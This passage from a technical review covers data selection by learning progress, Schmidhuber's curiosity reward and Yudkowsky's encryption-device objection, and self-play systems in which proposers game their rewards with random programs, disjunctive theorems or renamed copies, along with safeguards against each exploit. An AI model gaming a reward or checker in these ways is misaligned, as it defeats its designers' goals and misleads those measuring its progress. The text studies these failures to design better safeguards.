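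Model size also affects how strict the filter should be. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared keeping the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent of a pool, ranked by similarity to the target tasks. Keeping the top 3 per cent gave the highest accuracy when training used little computation, but progressively lighter filters overtook it as computation increased. Repetition wasn't the cause, because the models saw each text only once. The shift was much more gradual when a model of fixed size trained on more text, which suggests that larger models can learn more from mixed data.

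The strongest evidence against strict filtering comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). The researchers applied five standard filters to a raw web sample of about 670 million tokens, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 per cent of it, and trained models of different sizes for many passes. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computation, but it beat all five filters when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Some models even improved when the researchers added pages with the words in random order. Because the filters differed in kind as well as strictness, these results don't show how performance changes as selection on a single score gets stricter.

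A simple model shows why long training favours keeping more data. Suppose the average sample is worth 1 on the first pass, and each further pass is worth half as much as the one before. Sample values and scoring errors vary as in the first example. The table gives the total gain as a multiple of the gain from one pass over the whole pool.

| Share kept | Training equal to 0.1 passes over the pool | 1 pass | 4 passes |
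|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 1.17 | 1.56 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

The best share of the data to keep rises from 10 to 50 to 100 per cent as the training budget grows, even though the score's accuracy stays the same. The worse samples are still useful, and eventually the learner gains more from them than from repeating the better ones. The model doesn't account for harmful samples, such as those with wrong labels, which may be worth removing at any budget.

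In fine-tuning, moderate selection has often worked best. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) used a reference model to choose training tokens for a half-billion-parameter model. On Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult requests, the trained model scored 18.7 per cent when 20 per cent of the tokens were kept, 22.5 at 40 per cent, 20.9 at 60 and 19.3 at 80. *T-SHIRT* (2025), which uses a measure of instruction-following difficulty, reports that keeping 75 per cent of tokens worked best for one model and 50 per cent for another.

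*ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects data by a measured fall in the learner's own loss, which none of these experiments did. For each token in a response, the method subtracts the learner's current loss from the loss of an earlier version of the same model. It then rescales this difference, averages it with a measure of how strongly the token draws on the prompt, and trains on the tokens with the highest combined scores. The two versions of the model are identical at the start, so the progress part of the score is initially uninformative. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method improved results by up to 4.3 per cent over training on all tokens. Selecting by progress alone also beat training on all tokens, but combining the two scores usually worked better, as expected from the arithmetic if their errors are largely independent.

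This shows that selecting by progress can help, but not how selective an engineer can be before it stops helping. An experiment to find that limit would have to vary the share of data selected, from nearly all to a tiny fraction, and measure the gain on a target set at several training budgets.

### A moving learner

The best-known curve of this kind comes from reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against a reward model and compared the results with a "gold standard" reward that stood for the true goal. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward rose and then fell, and the fall was less steep if the reward model was larger or had more training data. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that experiment depended on the true reward. Their reason is that the reward models they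 examined had light tails, and light-tailed errors that were independent of the true reward wouldn't have caused a decline.

The parallel with data selection is limited, because a reward model usually stays fixed while the language model is optimised against it. In progress-based selection, the learner changes, so both the score and the true value of each sample change. Because the selector keeps measuring, chance errors don't build up as they would with a fixed score, although a different source may score too high by chance at each check. But errors caused by the sample itself, as with the coin-flip question, recur at each measurement.

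## What would an agent do if it only maximised learning progress?

An agent that acts in the world, unlike a selector that works from a fixed pool, can create new things to learn about. What it does therefore depends on which of them would yield the most learning progress. The debate about such an agent rests on thought experiments, so its conclusions depend on whether the premises of those experiments are right.

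### The compression-progress proposal

Schmidhuber proposes an agent that stores its whole history of observations, actions and rewards. A compressor keeps looking for shorter ways to encode that history. Whenever it finds one, the agent gets a curiosity reward equal to the number of bits saved, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for the actions that will bring the most reward over the agent's remaining life. Write h(t) for the history up to time t, and C(p, h) for the number of bits that compressor p needs to encode history h. The reward is then

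r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(t+1)).

The old and new compressors must encode the same history. Otherwise, walking from a busy street into a dark room would look like progress, because darkness takes fewer bits to encode.

This agent would soon abandon both a dark room and a screen of static, and Schmidhuber expected it to take up science and art instead. In his theory, an observation is beautiful if the observer needs few bits to encode it, and interesting while that number is falling. Scientists design experiments whose results a short law will compress. Music lovers avoid both songs they have just heard ten times and songs so strange that they can find no pattern in them. The punch line of a joke takes extra bits to encode at first, then fewer once the listener sees how it fits with something familiar. The main difference between science and art is that a scientist can write down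 the new regularity, while someone looking at a painting may only feel it.

Schmidhuber presented these ideas at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. A live report in The New Atlantis (2009) objected that people enjoy a Jackson Pollock painting for itself, not for the simple equations that may lie behind it. The better-known objection from the same conference is about what a machine with this reward would do.

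### The encryption objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised it in the questions after the talk. By his own account in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a later lecture, he told Schmidhuber that the best plan for such an agent would be to build something that encrypts a regular stream of data and then reveals the key. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that the device would generate its keys at random. The argument has six premises:

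1. The agent's only goal is to save as many bits as possible on its history.
2. It can build a device that picks a random key, encrypts a long run of 1s and displays the result.
3. It can't break the cipher, so until it has the key it must store the encrypted stream bit by bit.
4. Once the device displays the key, the agent can store the stream as "1s, encrypted with this key", and the bits saved count as reward.
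5. The device can pick a new key every time, so the agent can repeat this for as long as it likes.
6. The agent finds this plan and follows whichever plan pays most.

Suppose the key is 256 bits long and the stream is a million. The agent first stores all 1,000,256 bits, then replaces them with the key and a short program, saving about a million bits. No activity could save much more, because an agent can't save more bits than it receives. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store about 100,000 bits of sensory data per second over a lifetime. At that rate, each round would take about ten seconds.

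Science yields less reward because its discoveries also apply to later observations. If a law of motion shortens a million bits of observations to 100,000, the agent gets a reward of 900,000. But the next million bits of observations of falling objects take few bits to encode from the start, so they add no reward. A new key makes the next stream take as many bits to encode as the last one did at first. The device has to choose the key at random, because a key chosen by the agent would already be in its history.

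Schmidhuber (2010) gives a similar example in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*. Every red box in a room contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, every blue box contains noise, and the agent learns to open the next red box. Yudkowsky's device amounts to an endless supply of red boxes that the agent can build for itself.

The last premise is the easiest to doubt. A trained agent maximises its reward only approximately, and it might never discover a device that gives no reward until it is finished. But an agent that can plan would only need to work out that the finished device would give reward. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that people overlook such plans because they notice that science improves compression and conclude that a maximiser would do science, without asking whether something else improves it more. The problem is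 a case of Goodhart's law in which the agent can search far beyond the options its designer had in mind.

### Looks's caveats and the cost of computing

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a similar case, credited to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short random seed into a longer sequence that looks random, such as a seed of n bits into a sequence of 2n bits. An agent with limited computing power has to store all 2n bits until it looks up the seed, and then it needs only about n bits. A larger n gives a larger saving. Looks concludes that some things that count as interesting under Schmidhuber's definition would bore most people, which is a milder conclusion than Yudkowsky's.

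How much the seed is worth depends on whether computing time has a cost. If time is free, a short program can try every seed until one reproduces the start of the sequence, then generate the rest. That program needs to store only about n bits, so learning the seed saves nothing. Schmidhuber also offers a measure that adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so that halving the time is worth one bit. For n = 1,000, leaving out the fixed length of the program code, the approximate costs are:

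| How the agent encodes the 2,000 bits | Bits stored | Logarithm of running time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit by bit | 2,000 | 11 | 2,011 |
| By searching for the seed | 1,000 | 1,010 | 2,010 |
| From the known seed | 1,000 | 11 | 1,011 |

Under this measure, the seed still saves about 1,000 bits. (Looks puts the saving at only about log n, but that seems to count the time the search takes and leave out the n bits it has to store.)

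The same measure would reduce the agent's reward for a 256-bit key to roughly 250 bits, however long the stream, because searching for the key would add only about 256 bits for its running time. The agent could respond by using longer keys. With a key half as long as the stream, it would still save half the stream's length.

Even this assumes searches that the agent could never finish. A compressor that has to run its programs can't try 2²⁵⁶ keys, so for a real agent the key again saves almost the full million bits. Looks likewise notes that the problem disappears if computing time is unlimited, but that Schmidhuber designed the principle for agents with limited computing power.

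Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, with zero weight for pseudorandom sequences and a positive weight for the contents of books or images of faces. This would remove the reward for the device, but somebody would have to decide which data matters, much as an engineer does when choosing a target set. Good behaviour would then no longer follow from compression alone.

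His second caveat is that humans tend to discount a reward r at a delay of t hyperbolically, as r/(1 + t), so their preferences change as a reward gets closer. Offered a reward of 5 after five days or 8 after six, someone following this rule would choose the larger reward, because its discounted value is 1.14 and the smaller one's is 0.83. Five days later the choice is between 5 now and 8 tomorrow, and they would choose the smaller reward, because the values are now 5 and 4. Looks infers that people prefer art that limits how quickly they can use up its surprises, even if the total reward is smaller. An agent that maximised total compression progress would not have this preference.

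### Schmidhuber's replies

Schmidhuber's 2010 paper doesn't directly answer the encryption objection, but its agents normally have an external reward as well, for example for finding food or reaching a goal set by a teacher. The simplest version adds the two rewards. Schmidhuber argues that curiosity reward eventually vanishes in a world where there is nothing left to learn, whereas the need for food does not, which would make curiosity a temporary aid to other goals. But if a device keeps generating new keys, the curiosity reward doesn't vanish, and what the agent does depends on the relative weights of the two rewards. If each saved bit counts as one unit, the agent weighs the external reward against 100,000 units of curiosity reward per second.

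He also accepts that curiosity can "kill the cat", since someone can always design an environment in which it makes an agent do worse. He assumes that the real world is benign enough for this not to matter much. The encryption objection applies even in a benign world, because the agent itself creates the conditions that make its curiosity harmful.

His earlier design, from 1997, offers more protection. Two modules propose experiments and bet on the results, and whatever one wins the other loses. An encrypted stream that neither can predict gives neither an advantage. A module that had the key could win bets against the other, but only until the other learned to refuse them. Running experiments also counts against both modules.

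Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a related problem in 2011, in which an agent can put a device between its sensors and the world and show itself whatever it likes. They argued that agents built to maximise reward, reach a goal or predict correctly would all use the device to delude themselves. An agent built to gain knowledge of its environment would not, because it would learn nothing from signals it had written itself. The keys in Yudkowsky's device really are new information, so it isn't a delusion in this sense. But Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has unlimited computing power, so it could learn no more from a million-bit stream than the 256 bits of the key. An agent gets the huge reward only if it counts bits that it failed to compress for lack of computing power.

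### When the same progress pays twice

A simple sum shows when an agent can keep collecting reward for progress. Suppose a program measures the loss L on one fixed test after every round of training and adds up the signed changes:

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_{T−1} − L_T) = L₀ − L_T.

The sum telescopes, so the intermediate losses cancel and only the first loss minus the last remains. Because the loss can't go below zero, the total can't exceed L₀, however long training lasts. If the learner forgets something and learns it again, the gain from relearning only offsets the increase in loss from forgetting.

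The cancellation fails if only gains count, or if the size of every change counts whatever its sign. Take two tasks that interfere, so that each round of training raises the solve rate on one by 0.2 and lowers it on the other by 0.2. The selector alternates between them:

| Round | Trained on | Solve rate, A | Solve rate, B | Signed total | Gains only | Absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
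| Start | – | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

After 100 rounds the learner is back where it started. Learning a third task perfectly and never forgetting it would earn 1.0 under any of the three rules. The loop earns that much in five rounds if only gains count and in three if absolute changes count.

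Keeping the sign isn't enough if the program misses declines between measurements. Many programs measure performance on a task just before and just after training on it. In the example, such a program would record a gain of 0.2 every round, because A declines while the learner trains on B, when the program isn't measuring A. Schmidhuber similarly warns that a program that tests a predictor only on recent data can miss a decline on older data.

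A selector can fall into such a loop without planning it, since the agent has a lot to regain on a forgotten task, and the task soon looks promising again. The Minecraft agent from 2021 went through cycles of this kind when only improvements counted, and counting declines as well stopped them. This is consistent with the table, where absolute changes give twice as much reward, because the Minecraft selector didn't try to maximise its future total. It reacted to recent changes, so it returned to a skill that began to slip. A selector that planned ahead to maximise absolute progress would have a reason to let the skill slip.

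Schmidhuber's full proposal blocks these loops by testing every new compressor on the entire history. But that history is a test that keeps growing. Let a(t) be the number of bits that the newest observation adds before the compressor has learned from it. Adding up the rewards gives

total reward = initial code length + sum of all a(t) − final code length.

An agent that only maximises learning progress gets the most reward from data that takes many bits to encode when it arrives and far fewer later. Scientific observations can have this property until somebody finds the law behind them, but a device that uses a new key each time can keep producing such data.

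### A selector that cannot act

Some premises of the encryption objection still hold for a selector that only decides which samples from a fixed pool a language model sees next. The selector may follow only learning progress, and the learner has limited computing power. But the selector can't build a device or generate new keys. A pool of web pages may contain some encrypted text along with its key, but only a finite amount, and a network trained to predict the next token is unlikely to learn to decrypt it.

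A selector can create a forget-and-relearn loop from two interfering tasks, without a device or new data, because it controls the order of training. This works when the learning-progress signal ignores declines, rewards them or doesn't measure them. Testing on the same held-out samples from every source after each round, and counting declines as negative progress, rules these loops out.

Measuring progress on each new batch has the same weakness as measuring it on the growing history, on a smaller scale. The learner can reduce its loss on each batch just by memorising it, so total measured progress keeps rising as long as new samples arrive. With a fixed pool, new progress runs out after one pass unless the learner forgets. A selector that can also write data has no such limit, because it can keep producing problems that each depend on an arbitrary fact the learner can't work out before seeing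 the answer.

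## What happens when a model is trained to write data that scores well?

In self-play, one model, the proposer, writes the tasks that another, the solver, trains on. The two usually start as copies of the same language model, or are one model with two different prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks, such as short programs whose output the solver has to predict.
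2. The solver attempts each task several times.
3. A checker marks the attempts, for example by running the program.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the solver more likely to give correct answers, and the proposer more likely to write tasks with high apparent training value.

If a worthless kind of task scores well, the fourth step makes it more common in every round. The tasks the proposer ends up writing therefore depend on how its reward measures training value.

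### Rewards based on the solve rate

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe a model that proposes tasks to maximise its own learning progress, but the reward they use measures difficulty. If the solve rate is s, the proposer earns 1 − s when s is strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing otherwise. The reward that Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use in *R-Zero* is 1 − 2|s − ½|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. With eight attempts per task, the two formulas give:

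| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

In its first experiments, Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's combined average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent, using no training tasks written by people.

However, neither formula depends on whether the solver is improving. Suppose the proposer writes a short program that scrambles a number with arithmetic and then prints whether the result is odd, much like a simple version of the encryption device from the debate about curious agents. The program always gives the same output, but a solver that can't follow the scrambling has to guess. If it guesses right half the time, the task earns about 0.5 under the first formula and the highest possible expected reward under the second. Each new scrambling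 program earns the same rewards.

Absolute Zero's checker would accept this task. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. A program that prints the result of a coin toss would still pass half the time, because two tosses match that often.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, put the R-Zero formula into Absolute Zero and changed nothing else. Final validation accuracy fell by 2 per cent. They concluded that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of its design. The result counts against the idea that getting the difficulty right is enough, but such a small drop in one system doesn't show that aiming for a success rate of one half is worse.

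### Removing the checker

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much self-play depends on its checker. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. In some runs, a strict gate admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. In others, the gate was off. The researchers also varied the reward for predictions, basing it either on the true output or on how many of the model's own 16 answers agreed.

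With the gate on, accuracy rose from 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent, even when the solver's reward didn't use the true output. With it off, accuracy fell below 1 per cent in all four combinations of rewards tested. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps they earned nearly the maximum reward with almost no correct answers. Solvers rewarded for the true output failed because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, side effects or the way Python displays decimals, so the rewards carried little information.

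To separate the two causes, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. Without a checker to filter the tasks, solvers rewarded for correct answers now stayed near their starting accuracy of 53 per cent, while those rewarded for agreeing with themselves fell to 38 and 18 per cent. A strict checker therefore both keeps out ambiguous tasks and prevents solvers rewarded only for self-agreement from becoming less accurate.

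A small leak was hard to detect. When the gate let through 5 per cent of the programs that failed its test, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but validation accuracy hardly moved. Validation accuracy was still 65 per cent with a 20 per cent leak, but fell to 0.4 per cent with a 40 per cent leak. Even with the 40 per cent leak, the model scored 33 per cent on a broader mix of tests, slightly above the starting model's 31 per cent, though it would have scored 62 per cent with a strict gate. An engineer who compared the model only with its starting point could easily have missed the failure.

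However, the gate couldn't supply useful tasks. Late in training with a strict gate, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the older tasks.

### Answers decided by majority vote

R-Zero's proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, so there is no program to run to determine the correct answer. Instead, R-Zero samples ten answers from the solver and treats the most common one as correct. The "solve rate" in its reward is the share of answers that match this one. The solver trains only on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers match.

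Suppose the solver answers a question correctly 30 per cent of the time, makes one particular mistake 50 per cent of the time and gives various other wrong answers the rest of the time. The mistake usually wins the vote. About half the answers agree with it, so the question earns close to the maximum reward and passes the filter. Training then makes the mistake more common. Rewarding agreement near 50 per cent increases this risk, because it steers the proposer towards questions on which half the solver's answers contradict the answer treated as correct.

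The method still helped at first. Over three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to about 49 per cent. But performance eventually declined in models of every size Huang and colleagues tried. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, and larger models declined later. Worsening answer labels could explain the decline, since the proposer's questions keep getting harder while the labels still come only from the solver's own vote.

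Removing the filter lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7, and its mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4. The filter drops questions on which the answers hardly agree, and these are often ambiguous. It can't detect a mistake the solver makes consistently.

R-Zero also penalises repetition. It groups similarly worded questions and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group, so if 40 questions out of 100 are near-copies, each loses 0.4. Removing the penalty lowered the mathematics average to 45.8, a larger drop than removing the filter caused.

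### Valid tasks that don't help

A perfect checker can still admit useless tasks. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, so no answer is ambiguous or wrongly marked. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used Lean to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 target theorems. The proposer was given the statement of each target that the solver had not yet proved, and wrote a related, easier theorem. The difficulty part of its reward was 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on the new theorem. This part was zero for theorems the solver never proved and for the easiest 30 per cent. The program multiplied it by a score from a third model, the Guide, which judged whether the new theorem was relevant to the target and clearly stated.

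With the Guide removed, the proposer increasingly wrote theorems with long conclusions made of many clauses joined by "or". More than 80 per cent of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to almost ten times the usual length. A proof of "A or B or C" needs to establish only one of the three, so such a theorem can look complicated and still be provable often enough to earn a reward. The solver got many more provable theorems to train on but proved fewer targets.

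The Guide's effect on the final result was modest. Curves fitted to the training runs predicted that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the targets with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. That gap is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points below which the researchers advise caution. Showing the proposer an unsolved target mattered more. When the researchers removed the Guide and also stopped showing the proposer targets, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. A proposer that never trained couldn't develop bad habits, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote, and the results were worse than with a trained proposer and no Guide.

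Bailey and colleagues based the Guide's instructions on a long trial run, in which they read the generated theorems, noted their flaws and told the Guide to mark such theorems down. This works for exploits somebody has already noticed, but they expect that the Guide itself will have to learn as the problems get harder.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, address the same drift towards artificial complexity with a measure of diversity instead of a judge. They treat theorems as points in a network and prove that, if the network is well connected, a proposer that moves at random between neighbouring theorems is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. The diversity measure is meant to keep the proposer from working on theorems that aren't fundamental.

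### Paying for measured improvement

The most direct remedy is to train on the tasks and see whether they help. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, which introduces a method called SOAR. The program trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed questions and then tests the copy on a sample of hard problems. The proposer's reward is

accuracy of the trained copy − accuracy of the solver before training.

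This is the only reward in this section that directly measures learning progress on a target set. The proposer never sees the target problems. When its average reward stays above a threshold for several steps, a trained copy of the solver becomes the new starting point, so the proposer can't keep earning rewards for the same improvement.

Sundaram and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. They then trained new solvers on these hard problems together with the questions that had led to a replacement. These solvers found a correct answer within 32 attempts more often than solvers trained on the hard problems alone, by 9.3 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition questions, and by 4.2 points on a second set, HARP.

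The researchers also trained proposers to aim for a solve rate of one half. These lost about 70 per cent of the original model's diversity, and some of the solvers trained on their questions collapsed. Proposers rewarded for measured improvement kept their diversity, but only 33 per cent of their questions that led to a replacement came with correct answers, compared with 55 per cent for the other proposers. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied, well-formed questions matter more than correct answers for a solver that is stuck.

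That seems to conflict with the collapses that Pu and colleagues observed without a gate. The difference may be that SOAR tests the effect of each group on real problems before rewarding it. A group whose wrong answers do more harm than good gets a negative reward, even though the program never identifies which answers are wrong.

*GASP* (2026) points out that this reward requires repeated training and testing, which takes a lot of compute, and that it can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. If no copy solves any of them, every group earns zero. All the questions in a group also share one reward, so a useless question gets credit for the useful ones in its group.

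### Gradient alignment with a hidden target

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces these trial runs with an estimate from gradients, which scores each task separately. For every task that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all, the program takes the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution. It compares this with the gradient on a target set, and the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

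reward = g(x)·g(T) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(T)‖).

The researchers used the cosine instead of the inner product because a proposer could raise the inner product just by writing tasks with longer gradients. In one pair of runs, the cosine gave 58.3 per cent on coding tests and 48.1 on mathematics in the last quarter of training, compared with 56.0 and 45.2 for the inner product. The inner product had been ahead on mathematics for much of the run, but its results peaked midway and then declined. The decline would fit a proposer exploiting the inner product, though one run of each can't establish that.

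The main coding experiment used the same tasks and training method as Absolute Zero, with a 7-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver. The target set was 32 problems from MATH with their solutions. The proposer never saw them, and the solver trained only on coding tasks. The table shows average accuracy over the last quarter of training and, where there were three runs, the standard deviation between them.

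| Proposer's reward | Coding tests | Mathematics tests | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| None (only the solver's reward) | 55.0 | 48.0 | 1 |
| Difficulty (Absolute Zero) | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 3 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 | 3 |

Gradient alignment beat the difficulty reward on all eight tests, by an average of 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding result is more reliable, because the gain on mathematics is smaller than the variation between runs. The proposer trained with gradient alignment also had some exposure to mathematics, because its reward used solutions to mathematics problems and the difficulty reward did not.

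Computing the gradients also takes time, so a 200-step run took 95 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. At equal computing time, gradient alignment had no clear lead for most of the run. After 40 GPU-hours the difficulty reward was ahead on coding, by 55.0 to 53.2 per cent. Gradient alignment did not lead on both coding and mathematics until about 69 GPU-hours, when it was ahead by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

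The same study compared CompassPlay with SOAR, which the researchers reimplemented because they found no public code. Each update of the proposer needed 16 separate training runs and produced at most four different reward values across 256 tasks. After 109 GPU-hours, the solver scored 42.2 per cent on coding and 33.2 per cent on mathematics, which is worse than before self-play. This was a single run of 20 steps that departed from the original method in five ways, so it is better evidence of how hard SOAR is to run than of how well it can work.

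### Copying a visible target

The second CompassPlay experiment used the 3,323 Lean theorems from Bailey and colleagues, with separate models as proposer and solver. There was no outside set of solutions, so the program built a target for each task from the solver's own work. It showed the proposer a seed theorem that the solver had already proved and asked for a new theorem. The reward was the alignment between the gradient on the new theorem's proofs and the gradient on the seed's proof.

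The easiest way to match that gradient is to write the seed again. A theorem with different variable names has nearly the same proof, so the cosine is close to its maximum of 1. A theorem counted as a copy if its overlap with the seed was above 0.8, where overlap is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. By iteration 75, 96 per cent of the eligible theorems were copies. Under the difficulty reward, the share fell below 1 per cent by iteration 40. In one early iteration that was also checked, 77.5 per cent of the theorems were identical to their seeds after all the names were standardised.

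The checker couldn't prevent this, because every copy was a true theorem with a valid proof. The limits on solve rate couldn't prevent it either, because the solver still failed on these theorems in some of its attempts.

The repair was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor. If J is the overlap with the seed, then

reward = cosine × (1 − J).

A renamed copy with a cosine of 0.98 and an overlap of 0.95 now gets 0.05, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.40 and an overlap of 0.30 gets 0.28. With this factor, the share of copies stayed below 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 to 150.

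To see what each part contributed, the researchers compared the number of targets proved with the number under the difficulty reward, averaged over iterations 15 to 115:

| Reward | Copies at iteration 115 | Extra targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Rewarding novelty alone made the proposer write different theorems, but not useful ones. Surprisingly, the proposer that mostly copied did no worse than the one rewarded for difficulty. Practising theorems that the solver proves only some of the time may have helped, even when they were copies with new names. But each Lean result comes from a single run, and 13.6 theorems is 0.4 per cent of the target set, so the order of the three proposers could be partly luck.

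With the combined reward, the system proved as many targets in 93 iterations as it did in 150 with the difficulty reward, which saved 40 per cent of the GPU-hours. By iteration 150, it had proved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. New proofs come slowly by that stage, so a lead of about 20 theorems saves a lot of time.

The novelty factor compares each theorem only with its own seed. It doesn't penalise a proposer for writing the same new theorem for a hundred seeds, or for restating a seed in different terms. In the check with standardised names, 4.5 per cent of the theorems written under the combined reward were near-copies, but the ordinary overlap measure flagged only 1.5 per cent. The gap was similar under the difficulty reward (2.5 against 0.5 per cent), so there is no sign that the proposer had learned to evade the measure.

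### Open-ended tasks without a checker

No program can mark the answer to a request such as "help me plan a career change". *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer write a request and a hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the program calculates how much less likely that answer becomes once the hint is added. If the average log-probability per token falls from −0.50 to −0.60, the score is 0.10. The solver later trains to prefer the answer it gives with the hint.

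The score is meant to be high when the request is hard and the hint supplies something the solver lacked. But it measures only how much the hint changes the solver's output, so a misleading hint could score as high as a helpful one.

Huang and colleagues added two penalties to stop the proposer from inflating the score. The first subtracts 0.03 for every 100 characters in a hint beyond the first 200, so a 500-character hint loses 0.09. This strongly deters long hints, because the requests the solver eventually trained on scored only 0.04 to 0.06 on average, depending on their type. The second penalty works like R-Zero's and subtracts the share of the batch that belongs to the same group of similar requests as the one being scored.

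Neither penalty stops a short hint from giving away the answer. The researchers suspected that the highest-scoring pairs had this problem, so they trained the solver only on the lower-scoring half. This means the proposer earns its largest rewards for pairs that the program then discards. In a one-round test, the average over seven measures was 34.0 before training, 35.0 after training on the lower half, 34.0 after training on the upper half and 34.7 after training on all pairs. The differences are small, but they fit the suspicion that the highest scores are the least trustworthy.

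Their comparison with R-Zero also shows that training on a narrow range of tasks can weaken other abilities. After R-Zero's mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 10.4 to 14.9 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition problems, but fell from 43.1 to 37.6 on the strictest measure of following instructions.

### Which safeguard limits which exploit

Each safeguard works against a particular kind of bad task, and each leaves something out:

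| Exploit | What limits it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or random tasks | A strict checker | Random programs that happen to agree in two runs |
| Wrong answers that the solver agrees on | A checker that computes the answer | Nothing of this kind, but a majority vote offers no such protection |
| Valid tasks that teach nothing useful | A reward for progress on a hidden target, or a judge such as the Guide | Tasks that harm abilities the target doesn't cover |
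| Copies of a target the proposer can see | Hiding the target, or a novelty factor | Restatements in different words |
| Repeats within a batch | A duplication penalty | One skill practised in many different wordings |

The scrambling program from the start of this section gets past the checker, the novelty factor and the duplication penalty because its output is valid, new and different every time. A hidden target is the only safeguard in the table likely to stop the program even if nobody anticipated it. Learning the parity of one scrambled number shouldn't help with real problems, so the program's measured improvement and average alignment should both be close to zero.

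None of these experiments combined a strict checker, a hidden target and a novelty term. CompassPlay came closest. Its coding experiment used a strict checker and a hidden target, and its Lean experiment used a checker and a novelty factor.

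## Do progress-based selectors beat random sampling?

A selector can avoid noise, duplicates and useless tasks and still not be worth using. Random sampling requires no extra computation, draws from all of the data and has no score to exploit. On ordinary web text, most selectors related to learning progress haven't clearly beaten it in careful tests. They do better when much of the pool is worthless or harmful.

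### What a fair comparison needs

Selectors are supposed to save training time, so a comparison with random sampling has to include the time they spend on scoring. A training step has a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as long. Scoring a candidate by its loss takes another forward pass, or about a third of the time needed to train on it. A selector that scores ten candidates for each one it keeps needs about 1 + 10/3 = 4.3 times as long per step. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) measured 5.3 times for RHO-LOSS at this ratio. To break even, the learner would have to gain as much from one selected batch as from about five random ones.

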